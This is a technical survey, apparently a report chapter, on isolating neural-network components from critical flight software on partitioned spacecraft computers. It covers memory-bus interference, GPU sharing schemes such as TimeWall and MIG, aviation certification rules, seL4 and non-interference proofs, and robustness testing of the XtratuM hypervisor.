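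Engineers can use the longest measured access times to bound the extra time a task needs. Suppose the control task makes 20,000 accesses over the shared bus, and each can take up to 150 nanoseconds longer than it would without neighbours. The extra time is at most 20,000 × 150 ns = 3 ms, so the task needs at most 7.37 ms and fits its window. At 200 nanoseconds, it could need up to 8.37 ms, which would not fit. This calculation is pessimistic if several accesses wait at the same time, but too optimistic if the tests never produced the longest possible delay.

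The De-RISC project ran stress programs on the other cores to provoke long delays. According to eeNews Europe's *De-RISC updates its RISC-V space project*, these programs send a precisely known number of requests to a chosen part of the memory while engineers measure how the tested application's execution time changes. Repeating this with different amounts of traffic shows how sensitive the application is to each shared path.

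The statistics unit can also enforce a quota on interference and raise an interrupt when a core exceeds it. This is an advantage over MemGuard's budgets, which count accesses regardless of how much delay they cause. A program that sends a few very disruptive requests might stay within an access budget but exceed a quota on delay, provided that the delay appears on the bus that the unit monitors. Gómez Molinero and colleagues wrote before the project had validated the platform and give no measured delays.

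### What the aviation rules require

Aviation authorities have treated interference between cores as a certification problem for more than a decade. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released a position paper, CAST-32, in 2014 and a revised version, CAST-32A, in 2016, according to *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency turned this material into formal guidance, AMC 20-193, in 2022, and the FAA followed with AC 20-193 in 2024. Both guidance documents describe an accepted way to show that a multicore computer is safe for aircraft, but they do not apply to spacecraft.

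AMC 20-193 defines an interference channel as "a platform property that may cause interference between software ...". As *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) summarises the guidance, the applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, has to assess how these channels affect the applications, reduce every effect that matters and verify that the measures work. The effects include both delays and changes in what the software does. The guidance exempts cores that run the same software in lockstep to compare their results, and cores connected only by the data buses that avionics systems normally use.

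Finding every interference channel requires details of the chip's design that manufacturers do not always publish. Khelassi and colleagues had so little documentation for the Raspberry Pi's GPU that they modelled it as a single block. They check such a model by running combinations of small test programs, some that should interfere according to the model and some that should not. If a combination that should not interfere causes a delay, they have to correct the model.

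An applicant can reduce this work by showing robust partitioning. DO-297, the industry guidance for integrated modular avionics, uses this term for partitioning that prevents an application from having any unintended effect on the others. Following ARINC 653 does not guarantee robust partitioning, and Rapita Systems quotes a warning to this effect from the standard itself. The computer in the worked example could follow ARINC 653 in full and still lack robust partitioning, because the learned component more than doubles the control task's run time.

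With robust partitioning, developers can verify each application and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Without it, they can do so only for applications whose interference they have prevented or reduced to an acceptable level, and must test the rest with all the software running in its final configuration. This matters a lot for a learned component, which its developers may want to update often. New weights in the same architecture usually leave the memory traffic almost unchanged. A different architecture can change it greatly, and the integrator would then have to measure the control task's execution time again, even if the task's code had not changed.

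## Sharing GPUs and other accelerators between partitions

The hypervisor does not schedule work on accelerators. At the end of a window, it takes the core away from the running partition, but work the partition has already sent to a GPU can continue. The GPU has its own queues and scheduler, and it reads and writes memory without going through the cores' MMUs. Its driver is large and often closed-source, which makes the driver very hard to qualify.

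Aviation authorities have so far accepted GPUs mainly for simpler purposes such as display functions, which the FAA has approved (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems*). Their proposal started a project at the University of North Carolina, with the aircraft manufacturer Northrop Grumman, on using GPUs for planning and control. Several neural networks would then share one GPU, and the researchers warn that this sharing breaks the isolation that certification depends on.

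### The path of one inference request

Suppose the distance estimator from the earlier examples runs on an Nvidia GPU. The inference framework turns the network into a series of GPU operations: copying the image into the GPU's memory, running one or more computations for each layer, and copying the result back. For each operation, the framework calls Nvidia's CUDA library, which puts a command into a queue that the GPU reads directly. The hypervisor takes no part in this and has no information about how long each command will run.

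*Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) explains that the GPU has its own page tables, with a separate set for each program, and that only the driver in the operating system's kernel can change them. If two partitions share the GPU, this driver protects each one's GPU memory from the other, so it becomes part of the trusted software. An IOMMU can confine the GPU as a whole, as it does other DMA devices, but it cannot separate two partitions' work inside the GPU unless the GPU marks each memory access with the partition it belongs to.

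Time isolation can fail at the GPU's scheduler. By default, the GPU runs a list of programs in turn, giving each a time slice (2 ms in Bakita and Anderson's example). These slices are independent of the hypervisor's windows. If the estimator's window closes while its commands are still in the queue, the GPU keeps running them. A second partition that then starts using the GPU alternates with the leftover work and gets only about half the GPU's time until that work is done. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) adds that one program's data copies can overlap with another's computations even when the computations themselves take turns.

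The GPU then spreads each computation over its compute units, each of which is a group of cores with a small cache. All the units share a larger cache and the memory. On a chip where the GPU and the processor use the same memory, the GPU's traffic also slows the critical partitions. The bandwidth budgets described earlier don't prevent this, because they count only memory accesses by processor cores.

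Finally, the estimator waits for a CUDA call to signal that the result is ready. This call can return several milliseconds after the GPU has finished, for reasons that can't be inspected because the library is closed.

### One owner or a shared manager

The simplest design assigns the accelerator to one partition, as with a camera or a network link. Other partitions then can't delay that partition by using the accelerator, and only that partition needs the driver. But if the satellite has two learned components that use it, both have to run in the same partition, where a fault in one can damage the other.

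The partition that owns the accelerator can also act as a server, much like an input/output partition, and run other partitions' networks on request. The server can reject a request that would take too long, but every client depends on the server's driver and inference software. Each request also has to wait for the right time windows, so this arrangement suits long computations better than short ones.

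The METASAT project used a lighter arrangement, in which a manager partition decides which client partition can use the GPU at a given time, and the clients operate it themselves. Commercial embedded GPUs have drivers only for Linux, which Kosmidis (2023), in *The METASAT FPGA Prototype*, calls a "blocking point" for institutional missions, such as those of space agencies. Solé i Bonet and colleagues therefore chose Vortex, an open-source GPU design from Georgia Tech, and adapted its driver to run without Linux. Under RTEMS, the driver needed only recompiling. They compiled the GPU programs on the ground and built them into the flight software, because the system has no files to load them from.

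The prototype combines this GPU with four NOEL-V cores, each with a small AI unit called SPARROW. The processor and the GPU have separate memories so that neither can corrupt the other's data, and a controller the team designed moves data between them. The two therefore don't compete for memory, but every image and result has to be transferred from one memory to the other.

Before each use of the GPU, a partition requests exclusive access from the manager. The manager queues requests so that no partition waits forever while others take repeated turns. When the partition finishes, it must notify the manager. The manager can respond only in its own time window, which adds delay to each use. Solé i Bonet and colleagues describe no time limit on a turn, so a learned component that hung while holding the GPU could block the other partitions from using it. To recover, the manager would need a timeout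 and a way to reset the GPU.

The table adds the GPU to the times given earlier for one program running alone under XtratuM:

| Hardware | Cloud detection | Ship detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary core | 32.7 s | 664.8 s |
| Core with SPARROW | 17.4 s | 290.0 s |
| Vortex GPU | 58.6 s | 784.9 s |

The GPU was slower than an ordinary core because the team had built a very small version, with a single compute unit. The times also include moving data to and from the GPU. For both reasons, they don't show how fast a full-sized GPU would be.

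If the two programs had shared the GPU in turns of equal length, cloud detection would have taken about twice as long as it did alone. The slowdown of more than five times mentioned earlier suggests that ship detection held the GPU for much longer in each turn, although waiting for the manager may also have contributed. Taking turns fairly therefore doesn't guarantee each program an equal share of GPU time, and bounding the delay requires limiting the length of each turn.

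### Admitting work only if it fits the window

Partitions can also take turns on the accelerator in fixed windows, as they do on a core. Interrupting a GPU computation at the end of a window is often too expensive, even where the hardware can do it, and some accelerators cannot do it at all. The system therefore has to check each operation before it starts:

remaining time in the window ≥ worst-case length of the operation

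If the condition fails, the operation waits for the partition's next window. The last part of a window, in which an operation may no longer start, is called its forbidden zone.

Suppose the learned component has the GPU for the first 40 ms of every 100 ms. One inference consists of a 2 ms copy, ten computations of up to 6 ms each and a final 1 ms copy, or up to 63 ms in total. If it starts as the window opens, the first copy and six computations finish by 38 ms. The seventh could need 6 ms and only 2 ms remain, so it waits. The last four computations and the final copy run in the next window, and the result is ready by 125 ms.

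Without the check, the seventh computation would run until 44 ms and take 4 ms from the next partition that uses the GPU. With the check, the learned component loses 2 ms here and could lose almost 6 ms in a worse case. Dividing the work into shorter computations reduces this loss. Thirty computations of 2 ms would fill the first window exactly and finish at 123 ms, though each extra launch adds overhead. A single computation of 60 ms could never start, because no window is long enough for it.

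### TimeWall

Amert, Tong and colleagues, in *TimeWall* (2021), built this check into a research version of Linux as part of the North Carolina project. Their test program detected pedestrians in video with a conventional vision algorithm that needs 78 GPU operations per frame. To set the forbidden zones, they measured each operation over 25,000 frames, both on the GPU and from the processor that requested it. The table gives three of the operations, in microseconds:

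| Operation | Longest on the GPU | 99.95th percentile from the processor | Longest from the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy image in | 77 | 200 | 5,247 |
| First computation | 27 | 161 | 1,393 |
| Copy result out | 29 | 57 | 1,300 |

The longest times measured from the CPU were up to about 70 times as long as those measured on the GPU. Amert and colleagues ruled out interrupts and changes in clock speed, and traced the delays to the CUDA library. Some launches took several milliseconds, and the library sometimes reported completion several milliseconds late. Because the library is closed-source, they could not find the cause, and they suspect other delays of this kind exist.

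A forbidden zone based on the longest processor time would prevent the first copy from starting in the last 5.2 ms of a 20 ms window, although the copy takes the GPU less than 0.1 ms. TimeWall instead combines a time budget with a timer. The budget is the 99.95th percentile plus a 10% margin, or 220 microseconds for this copy. If less than that remains in the window, the copy waits. Otherwise the launch may begin, and the operating system sets a timer for 77 microseconds before the window ends. If the library is still launching the copy when the timer goes off, the operating system suspends the program and the copy does not start in that window.

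An operation can also finish on the GPU in time but exceed its budget because the library reports its completion late. TimeWall then signals the program, which drops the frame. With 78 operations per frame, the chance that at least one exceeds the 99.95th percentile is 1 − 0.9995⁷⁸, or about 3.8%. The added margin reduced the measured rate to 1.6%. A video tracker can usually tolerate a dropped frame, but if a distance estimator dropped one, attitude control would be left with an older estimate.

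In the main test, two partitions alternated in 20 ms windows on a desktop-class Nvidia GPU. One ran three copies of the pedestrian detector, and the other ran programs designed to disturb the caches and the GPU. Across 75,000 frames, the detector's average response time was 14.8 ms without the disturbing programs and 14.6 ms with them. It dropped 1,212 frames in one case and 1,238 in the other. Switching the GPU between partitions took about 0.1 ms. The longest response time was 19.4 ms under TimeWall and 42.9 ms with an ordinary lock that ignored the ends of windows.

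These results depend on programs cooperating. Each program has to call the check itself and state how long its operation can take, and Amert and colleagues acknowledge that nothing forces it to do so. A learned component with a corrupted inference library could skip the call or understate the time. To contain untrusted software, the check has to sit in a server partition or another trusted layer through which all GPU commands pass, and that layer needs its own list of worst-case times.

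By 2024, the project had demonstrated TimeWall on a simulated quadcopter, where it separated flight-critical tasks from auxiliary ones. Anderson, Smith and colleagues reported in *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) that they were moving the demonstration to a physical drone.

### Accelerators that cannot interrupt a task

AMD's Versal chips contain an array of small processors, called AI Engines, that cannot interrupt a task once it has started. *Enabling Mixed-Criticality Applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (Sprave, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for critical and less critical tasks to share the array, with one processor dispatching work to the others. If a critical task is at risk of missing its deadline, the dispatcher reserves a processor that has been running less critical work, but the critical task cannot start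 until that processor finishes its current task.

The critical task has a deadline of 45 ms and a worst-case execution time of 25 ms, so it must start within 20 ms. Taking over a processor needs up to 0.2 ms, about half for the dispatcher's steps and half for the less critical task to finish, so the dispatcher must act by 19.8 ms. If the less critical task were a network layer that ran for 6 ms, the takeover could last 6.1 ms and the dispatcher would have to act by 13.9 ms. The longest piece of untrusted work thus determines how early the dispatcher must start the takeover.

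In a test with three processors, this design completed twice as many lower-criticality tasks as a fixed assignment, provided the critical tasks kept to their expected execution times. The work stays on the array while it runs, which avoids most interference from the rest of the chip. However, the 6 ms in the example must be a true upper bound, because nothing can stop a task that exceeds it.

### Dividing the compute units

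Taking turns wastes much of a large GPU. Bakita and Anderson found that an image-detection network used only 40% of the compute units on one Nvidia GPU on average. If different programs could use separate units at the same time, the GPU would do more work and the programs would wait less. Four methods for Nvidia GPUs offer different degrees of separation:

| Method | Compute units | Memory bandwidth | Division |
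|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Limits how many a program uses, but not which | Shared | Fixed when the program starts using the GPU |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Gives each program its own group | Divided | A few fixed sizes |
| Green Contexts | Gives each program its own group | Shared | Small steps |
| nvtaskset | Gives each program chosen pairs of units | Shared | Adjustable while programs run |

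MPS provides the weakest separation. Bakita and Anderson showed, in an experiment with three programs, that two programs each limited to half the GPU can end up on the same half while the other half stays idle. Each program keeps its own address space, but an invalid memory access by one can crash all the programs that share the service. A memory overrun in another network could therefore stop a learned component's inference, even though the page tables protected the component's data.

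Bakita and Anderson built nvtaskset to assign each program specific compute units. They tested it with a large matrix multiplication on 57% of an Nvidia A100 while other programs used the rest. When those programs made heavy use of memory, MIG protected the multiplication best and nvtaskset came close. When they mainly used the compute units, nvtaskset protected it better than MIG. nvtaskset still relies on MPS to run programs side by side, so a crash in one can spread to others. A library inside each program selects the units, so a badly corrupted program could in principle select other units.

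MIG separates programs more thoroughly by dividing the memory as well, but Nvidia offers it only on its most expensive data-centre GPUs. MIG also leaves some of the chip unused. On the A100, 5 of the 54 pairs of compute units are inaccessible when MIG is on. On the newer H100, the loss is 6 to 15%, depending on how the chip is divided.

Networks running on separate compute units of a GPU can still affect each other through the shared power supply. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two networks side by side on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and used Green Contexts to give each network four of the GPU's eight compute units. When both networks were busy, the computer approached its 20 W limit and at times cut the GPU's clock speed to about half. Inferences then missed their deadlines, even though each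 network stayed on its own units. On a related computer with a higher power limit and the GPU's clock fixed at 1.02 GHz, isolation was nearly complete. An integrator should fix the clock at a speed that the power supply can sustain with every unit busy.

Even MIG did not isolate the networks fully. When Martín and colleagues ran two copies of a large image network at high rates on an A100, a few inferences still missed their deadlines. Sharing is also harder if the GPU also has to draw a display while it runs a network. *VUDA* (2026) explains that graphics and computing work reach the compute units by different routes, so limiting where computations may run does not directly restrict graphics.

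Dividing a GPU by both time and compute units can recover some of the time lost to waiting. *Predictable GPU Sharing in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Ali, Tong and colleagues, 2024) extended TimeWall so that two partitions can use the GPU in the same window, each with its own reserved compute units. Within a partition, the system fits each operation to the free units and starts it only if it will finish before the window ends. This reduced the longest time that lower-priority work can block a task by up to 50%. The analysis treats copying data as instantaneous and assumes that other methods control the GPU's memory, so a real system would need extra margins.

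A newer proposal, *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), removes the CPU from the time-critical path. The GPU runs every step from sensor input to result on compute units that engineers reserve in advance, which avoids the unpredictable launch calls that caused problems in TimeWall. However, the hypervisor would have even less control over the work, because the GPU would no longer wait for a partition's window before starting the next inference.

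On a partitioned spacecraft, these methods do not give the hypervisor control over how the GPU is divided. MPS and nvtaskset, for example, divide a GPU between Linux programs that share one driver. If those programs ran in different partitions, the hypervisor would need its own way to enforce the division, or the integrator would have to trust the Linux driver to isolate them.

### A small AI unit inside the core

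SPARROW avoids most of these problems because it is part of the processor core. It performs the same calculation on several 8-bit numbers at once, using the core's existing integer registers. A partition uses it through ordinary instructions, so it needs no separate queue or scheduler. The MMU checks addresses as usual, and when the partition's window ends, the timer interrupt stops a SPARROW calculation along with the rest of the program.

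The hypervisor needs little extra code to support SPARROW. It has to save the control register that SPARROW adds when it switches partitions, but SPARROW has no large memory of its own to clear or reload. The current XtratuM supports the unit, according to BSC's *METASAT celebrates important advances in satellite design and virtualization* (2024). According to Kosmidis, SPARROW is at least 30% smaller than conventional vector units with similar performance. Kosmidis also expects that engineers will be able to qualify it in steps because it requires only small changes to the core.

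In early tests, one core with SPARROW was about as fast as four ordinary cores, and four cores with SPARROW were about 15 times as fast as one without. The gain was smaller for complete networks, at 1.9 times for cloud detection and 2.3 times for ship detection. One likely reason is that the team adapted only the most important layer types to use the unit.

A separate GPU can be much larger than an accelerator that fits inside a core, and several partitions can use it at different times. Kosmidis therefore assigns the SPARROW units inside the cores to highly critical software that needs moderate AI acceleration, and the GPU to tasks that need very high performance. Partitions using SPARROW still compete for the shared cache and memory, but each core has its own unit, so they never wait for an accelerator.

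## How the isolation guarantee is stated, proved and tested

Developers may build a learned component less rigorously than the critical software beside it only if the isolation between the two is dependable. Engineers have to define that isolation before they can prove or test it.

### Rushby's criterion

Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, compares a partitioned computer with an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and all messages between partitions travel over dedicated lines. A partitioned computer meets Rushby's "Gold Standard" if it contains faults as well as the imaginary system would.

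The criterion requires partitioning to remove only the hazard that sharing adds, which is that a mistake in one program's design or code can affect another program. It does not require protection against a breakdown of the shared processor. Such a breakdown stops all partitions, but a program with its own processor would also stop if that processor broke down, and only duplicate hardware helps in either case.

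Developers cannot run tests on an imaginary system, so Rushby adds an alternative criterion for them. The software in a partition must behave and perform the same regardless of the software in the other partitions. The attitude control team can then test its program on the real computer with the other partitions empty or filled with simple stand-ins, and expect the same results after a neural network is loaded into one of them. Taken literally, the criterion would forbid all communication between partitions, so it needs an exception for intended messages.

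For memory and devices, the criterion requires the protection described earlier. For time partitioning, it requires more than a fixed window on the processor, because a partition must not affect the service another gets from any shared resource, including the speed, delay and regularity of that service.

Rushby recommends partitioning even between programs of equal criticality. A program that overwrites another's memory may keep working normally, so tests of that program can easily miss the fault. According to accounts that Rushby cites, the Soviet probe Phobos 1 suffered such a fault when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

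### The conditions in DO-178C

DO-178C is the industry standard for developing aircraft software. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) compares the standard's partitioning conditions with those of other industries. The table gives the three conditions the paper quotes, with an example of how a learned component could violate each.

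| Condition | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| A component must not contaminate another's code, input/output or data storage | The camera driver writes an image into attitude control's memory |
| A component may use shared processor resources only during its scheduled time | Inference continues after the window closes |
| A failure of hardware that only one component uses must not harm the others | A broken camera sends so many interrupts that attitude control runs late |

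"Contaminate" covers writing but not reading. DO-178C calls for memory protection that at least stops a partition from writing outside its own areas, so the LEON2's write protection could be enough.

The condition on processor time is weaker than Rushby's. A learned component that runs only in its own windows satisfies it, even if its memory traffic slows a program on another core. Showing that all three conditions hold therefore does not show that attitude control will perform the same whatever other programs are running.

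### Removing one partition's steps

Computer security researchers developed a mathematical version of this idea, called non-interference, in the 1980s. One user's actions do not interfere with another's view of a system if deleting those actions would leave that view unchanged. *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1999) adapted non-interference to partitions.

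Let S be the sequence of commands that all partitions execute on the shared computer, and let run(S) be the list of results. Let keep(…, A) delete everything that does not belong to partition A. Partitioning works if

keep(run(S), A) = run(keep(S, A))

for every partition A and every sequence S that follows the access rules. On the left, the computer runs everything, and an observer then looks only at A's results. On the right, A's commands run alone from the start. If the two lists differ, another partition has affected A.

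In the following example, r is the satellite's rotation rate, c is a thruster command and d is a distance estimate. The last column shows what happens if a configuration error puts r and d in the same memory location.

| Step | Partition | Operation | All steps | Learned component removed | All steps, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attitude control | Set r to the sensor reading | 2 | 2 | 2 |
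| 2 | Learned component | Set d to 40 | 40 | – | 40 |
| 3 | Attitude control | Set c to −3 × r | −6 | −6 | −120 |
| 4 | Learned component | Reduce d by 1 | 39 | – | 39 |

With a correct configuration, attitude control gets 2 and −6 whether or not the learned component runs. With the configuration error, step 2 overwrites the rotation rate, and attitude control commands a thrust twenty times too strong. The learned component still gets 40 and 39, so checking its results would not reveal the error.

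Messages between partitions complicate the comparison. If the learned component sends a value d to attitude control through a port, deleting the learned component's steps would leave the port empty and change attitude control's results, even though nothing was wrong. Di Vito therefore gives each partition a separate memory in the comparison but keeps one common store for messages. Attitude control then receives the same value of d in the comparison as on the shared computer, so any remaining difference must have come through an undeclared path.

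The common store could also mix up its contents, for example by putting a distance into a channel for commands. A further theorem rules this out by reversing the arrangement, giving the partitions one common memory and each port a separate store. It shows that the ports are independent, but not that each one delivers its messages correctly. Both theorems still hold if the learned component sends a wrong distance through its own port.

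Di Vito checked the proofs with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The version without messages needed nine supporting lemmas, and the version with messages needed about twenty. The model covers only space partitioning. Its traces record results and their order but not when they occurred, so if another partition doubled attitude control's run time, the trace would not change.

### What the guarantee assumes

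The theorem holds only if each memory location or device belongs to at most one partition and commands use only what belongs to their own partition. A configuration error can violate this condition without any fault in the hypervisor.

Suppose the integrator sets the start address of the learned component's memory 4 KiB too low. The component's first page is then also attitude control's last page, which could cause the error in the table. Both partitions have valid page-table entries for the shared page, so the MMU allows every write and the health monitor receives no report. The attitude control team would also miss the overlap when testing beside a stand-in that never writes to that page.

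A simple tool can catch overlapping memory areas by sorting them by address and checking that each ends before the next begins. It can't catch mistakes that create no overlap. If the integrator assigns the thruster registers to the learned component instead of the input/output partition, every resource still has exactly one owner, as the guarantee requires. The isolation works as configured, but the learned component controls the thrusters. Someone who knows the purpose of each partition has to review the assignments.

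The guarantee also assumes that the hypervisor and hardware are correct. In space, radiation can flip bits, and Rushby warns that a single flipped bit in the MMU could redirect a partition's accesses into another's memory. With 4 KiB pages, flipping the lowest bit of a page number redirects accesses to the neighbouring page, and flipping the ninth-lowest bit redirects them to a page 1 MiB away. Every later access through the corrupted entry would go to the wrong place until something reloaded the entry. Rushby therefore prefers an MMU that tolerates faults, or one that only checks addresses without translating them. With a check-only MMU, a forbidden access needs two simultaneous faults, a wrong address and a wrong check.

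### Formal proofs of separation kernels

Di Vito proved a property of an abstract design. To rely on an actual kernel, engineers also have to know that its code matches the design. The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Klein (2009) describes the first version, a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Zhao (2015) reports in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* that the project found 160 bugs in about 8,700 lines of C, 16 during testing and 144 during the proof.

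Code can be correct and still allow interference if its specification permits it, so the seL4 team also had to prove isolation. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind seL4, presented a non-interference theorem for the kernel's C code, the first for a general-purpose kernel. Heiser (2026) explains that the proofs of confidentiality, integrity and availability combine with the proof of correctness, so they apply to the implementation. On some processors, further proofs extend to the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

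The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what engineers must establish by other means:

| Outside the proofs | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm | It enters and leaves the kernel correctly |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | It starts the kernel in the right state |
| Management of caches and stored address translations | It works and does not alter the kernel's behaviour |
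| Devices that use DMA | There are none, or they behave properly |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts |
| Timing channels | The confidentiality proof does not cover them |

The DMA assumption matters most for a learned component with a camera. The seL4 Foundation requires drivers for such devices to be formally verified for the proofs to carry over, and an ordinary Linux camera driver is not. The integrator could give the camera to a small verified partition. An IOMMU could also confine the device, but the argument for isolation would then depend on the IOMMU and the code that configures it.

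Defects do occur in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes two that affected even verified configurations. One, in cache maintenance, could crash the whole system. The other, in switching between programs, could change the value of a register belonging to another program. Neither defect contradicted the proofs. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the following release, 17.0.0, fixed more problems in code that the proofs do not cover, several of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

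Timing is the largest gap for control software. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports verified upper limits on the run time of seL4's own operations on one older Arm processor, which help engineers calculate how long the kernel can delay a program. In 2026, developers completed a correctness proof on RISC-V for the configuration that supports mixed-criticality systems, while the same proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way. Neither result limits how much a neural network can slow another core through a shared cache or memory.

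Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. Some seL4 configurations have no proof, and isolation also depends on how engineers design and initialise the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes an initialisation step that provably sets up the system according to its description. This removes one source of configuration errors, but if the description gives the thrusters to the wrong partition, the system will have the same mistake.

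Researchers have verified parts of other kernels, including PikeOS and INTEGRITY-178B, an American aircraft system. In 2015, Zhao found only two separation kernels certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security. That level requires formal methods for the design, but the link from the design to the code is usually informal.

### Qualifying XtratuM on LEON3

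Space projects more often rely on documented development and extensive testing. ESA's *IMA Separation Kernel Qualification Campaign* (2019) describes this process for XtratuM on a single-core LEON3. The project took 36 months, had a budget of €500,000 and aimed at criticality category B. The Greek company TELETEL led it and built the test equipment, while fentISS revised the hypervisor and its documentation.

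The companies tested XtratuM against its own technical specification on a real processor board and found no functional faults. Test coverage exceeded 95%. They also used 46 test scripts based on a general test plan for separation kernels from an earlier ESA project. TELETEL and Thales Alenia Space each ran these on a simulator:

| Outcome | TELETEL | Thales Alenia Space |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 33 | 28 |
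| Failed because the test plan and XtratuM's specification disagreed | 11 | 11 |
| Failed because of the simulator's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Failed because of an incompatible simulator version or a serial link problem | 0 | 5 |

Most of the failures behind the 72% and 61% pass rates have little bearing on isolation. For example, the plan specified that the health monitor's log would deliver its newest entry first, whereas XtratuM delivers the oldest first. The plan also relied on memory areas that a program can execute but not read, which XtratuM does not offer.

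A more worrying disagreement occurred when a program asked XtratuM to reset a partition but gave an invalid reset mode. XtratuM reported success, whereas the plan called for an error. The companies accepted this because it did not contradict XtratuM's specification. However, a program that makes such a request has probably gone wrong, and an error code would give it a chance to detect the problem.

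As of December 2019, the team had not finished testing against the general requirements on real hardware. Its timing analysis covered the run times of XtratuM's own functions. ESA planned a follow-up for multicore processors, where interference cannot be determined from the single-core results.

### Robustness and fault-injection tests

Ordinary tests mostly check that correct requests produce correct results. A learned component with a damaged inference library might make requests that no sensible programmer would write, and the hypervisor must survive those too. *Separation Kernel Robustness Testing* (Grixti, Sammut and colleagues, 2016) reports on testing XtratuM with requests of this kind. The tests used ESA's simulated EagleEye satellite and made the requests from its fault-handling partition, which has special rights.

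They assigned a few test values to each type of number, such as zero, one, and the largest and smallest possible values, and then tried every combination. The hypercall that resets a partition takes one signed number with 8 test values and two unsigned numbers with 5 each, which gives 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 tests. In total, they ran 2,662 tests on 39 of XtratuM's 61 hypercalls and found nine problems, all in three hypercalls:

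| Hypercall | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the system | It accepted invalid modes and reset the whole computer | It now returns an error |
| Set a timer | Very short intervals could halt the hypervisor or crash the simulator, and it accepted negative ones | It now rejects intervals that are negative or under 50 microseconds |
| Run a batch of hypercalls | It did not check the batch's address, and a long batch could delay the next partition | The developers temporarily removed it |

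Batching hypercalls can break time isolation even when the service works as designed. A switch between partitions has to wait for the hypercall in progress to finish. If XtratuM treated a batch of 100 calls as a single request, and each took as long as the slowest call measured on the LEON2, the next partition could start about 9 milliseconds late.

Tests during XtratuM's development had missed these problems. Grixti and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration of the method, because it left out hypercalls without parameters and did not vary the state of the system. Their tests detected crashes, hangs and unexpected resets, but they did not check every return code by hand, so they could have missed a hypercall that accepted an invalid value without reporting an error, like the one in the later qualification tests.

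Fault injection tests isolation by deliberately introducing errors into a running system. *Experiences from Verifying a Partitioning Kernel Using Fault Injection* (2009) reports two vulnerabilities in a partitioning extension for a small real-time kernel. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) describes preliminary tests that injected faults into the interrupt, trap and hypercall handlers of Jailhouse, an open-source partitioning hypervisor that starts from Linux. In one case, Jailhouse listed a malfunctioning partition as running. An operator could still shut the partition down and recover its processor core and devices, but only after noticing the failure.

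Such tests are good at finding defects but cannot show that none remain. A single hypercall with two 32-bit parameters has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and its result may also depend on the state of the system. A proof covers all of these cases, provided its assumptions hold. Tests on the real computer complement the proof because they also exercise the boot code, assembly code and hardware, which the proof may assume to be correct.

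### Why following ARINC 653 is not enough

ARINC 653 standardises the interface to applications, but it does not specify how to build the partitioning or what evidence shows that it works. The industry developed DO-297 partly to fill this gap, as Rapita Systems explains in a joint article with Wind River, the maker of VxWorks.

A compliance test can show that a port delivers a message and that a partition starts in the right window. Robust partitioning also requires that some events never happen, whatever the applications do. For example, two kernels could pass the same interface tests and follow the same schedule table, even though only one of them stops DMA transfers at the end of a window or limits how late a partition switch can occur.

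Isolation also depends on the processor, because its cores can interfere with one another. Engineers therefore need evidence for the exact combination of kernel, hardware and configuration that will fly.

### When the code is hostile

The guarantee so far concerns faulty software, but an attacker could also make a learned component hostile by altering one of its libraries or a model update. Engineers could then no longer argue that a dangerous request is too unlikely to occur, because the attacker would look for one. A hypercall defect that a faulty program might never trigger would therefore be a serious weakness.

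Secrecy also becomes important. Rushby gives the example of two partitions that take turns using the same temporary memory. If each starts afresh in every window and never relies on what the memory contains, data left by one cannot harm the other, so the arrangement meets the safety requirement. It fails the security requirement because a hostile partition could read what its predecessor left behind. To prevent this, the hypervisor would have to clear the memory at each switch or give each partition its own. If a partition resumes where it stopped, as under XtratuM, sharing would be unsafe even without an attacker, because the other partition could change its unfinished work between its windows.

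Information can also leak through a timing channel, where one partition learns something about another from when events happen or how long they take. According to Cesarano and colleagues, safety requires that one partition's use of a resource not reduce what is available to another, while security also requires that the other partition be unable to detect that use. For example, if a partition may use time that attitude control leaves unused, the amount it receives reveals how busy attitude control was. A safety analysis could approve this arrangement because it does not threaten attitude control's deadlines.

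A fixed schedule without borrowing closes this channel. Designers can also pad an operation so that it always takes the same time, which uses some processor time but keeps the system predictable. Rushby notes that security engineers often add random delays or make clocks less precise instead, typically to reduce a channel below 10 bits per second. Even at that rate, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in under half a minute. Random delays are also a poor choice on a spacecraft because they introduce the irregular timing that partitioning is supposed to prevent.

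ESA's catalogue of threats to space systems includes an entry on partitioned computers, *Compromise of another partition in Time and Space Partitioning OS* (2022). It describes how an attacker who controls one partition could reach a critical one through ports the hypervisor allows. It lists partitioning as the mitigation and describes security components that monitor or encrypt all messages between partitions. Encryption can protect a message from other partitions and confirm its sender, but it does not help if the sender is compromised. The critical program therefore has to check the length, format and range of every message it receives. The integrator can further reduce the exposure by leaving out every port the mission does not need.

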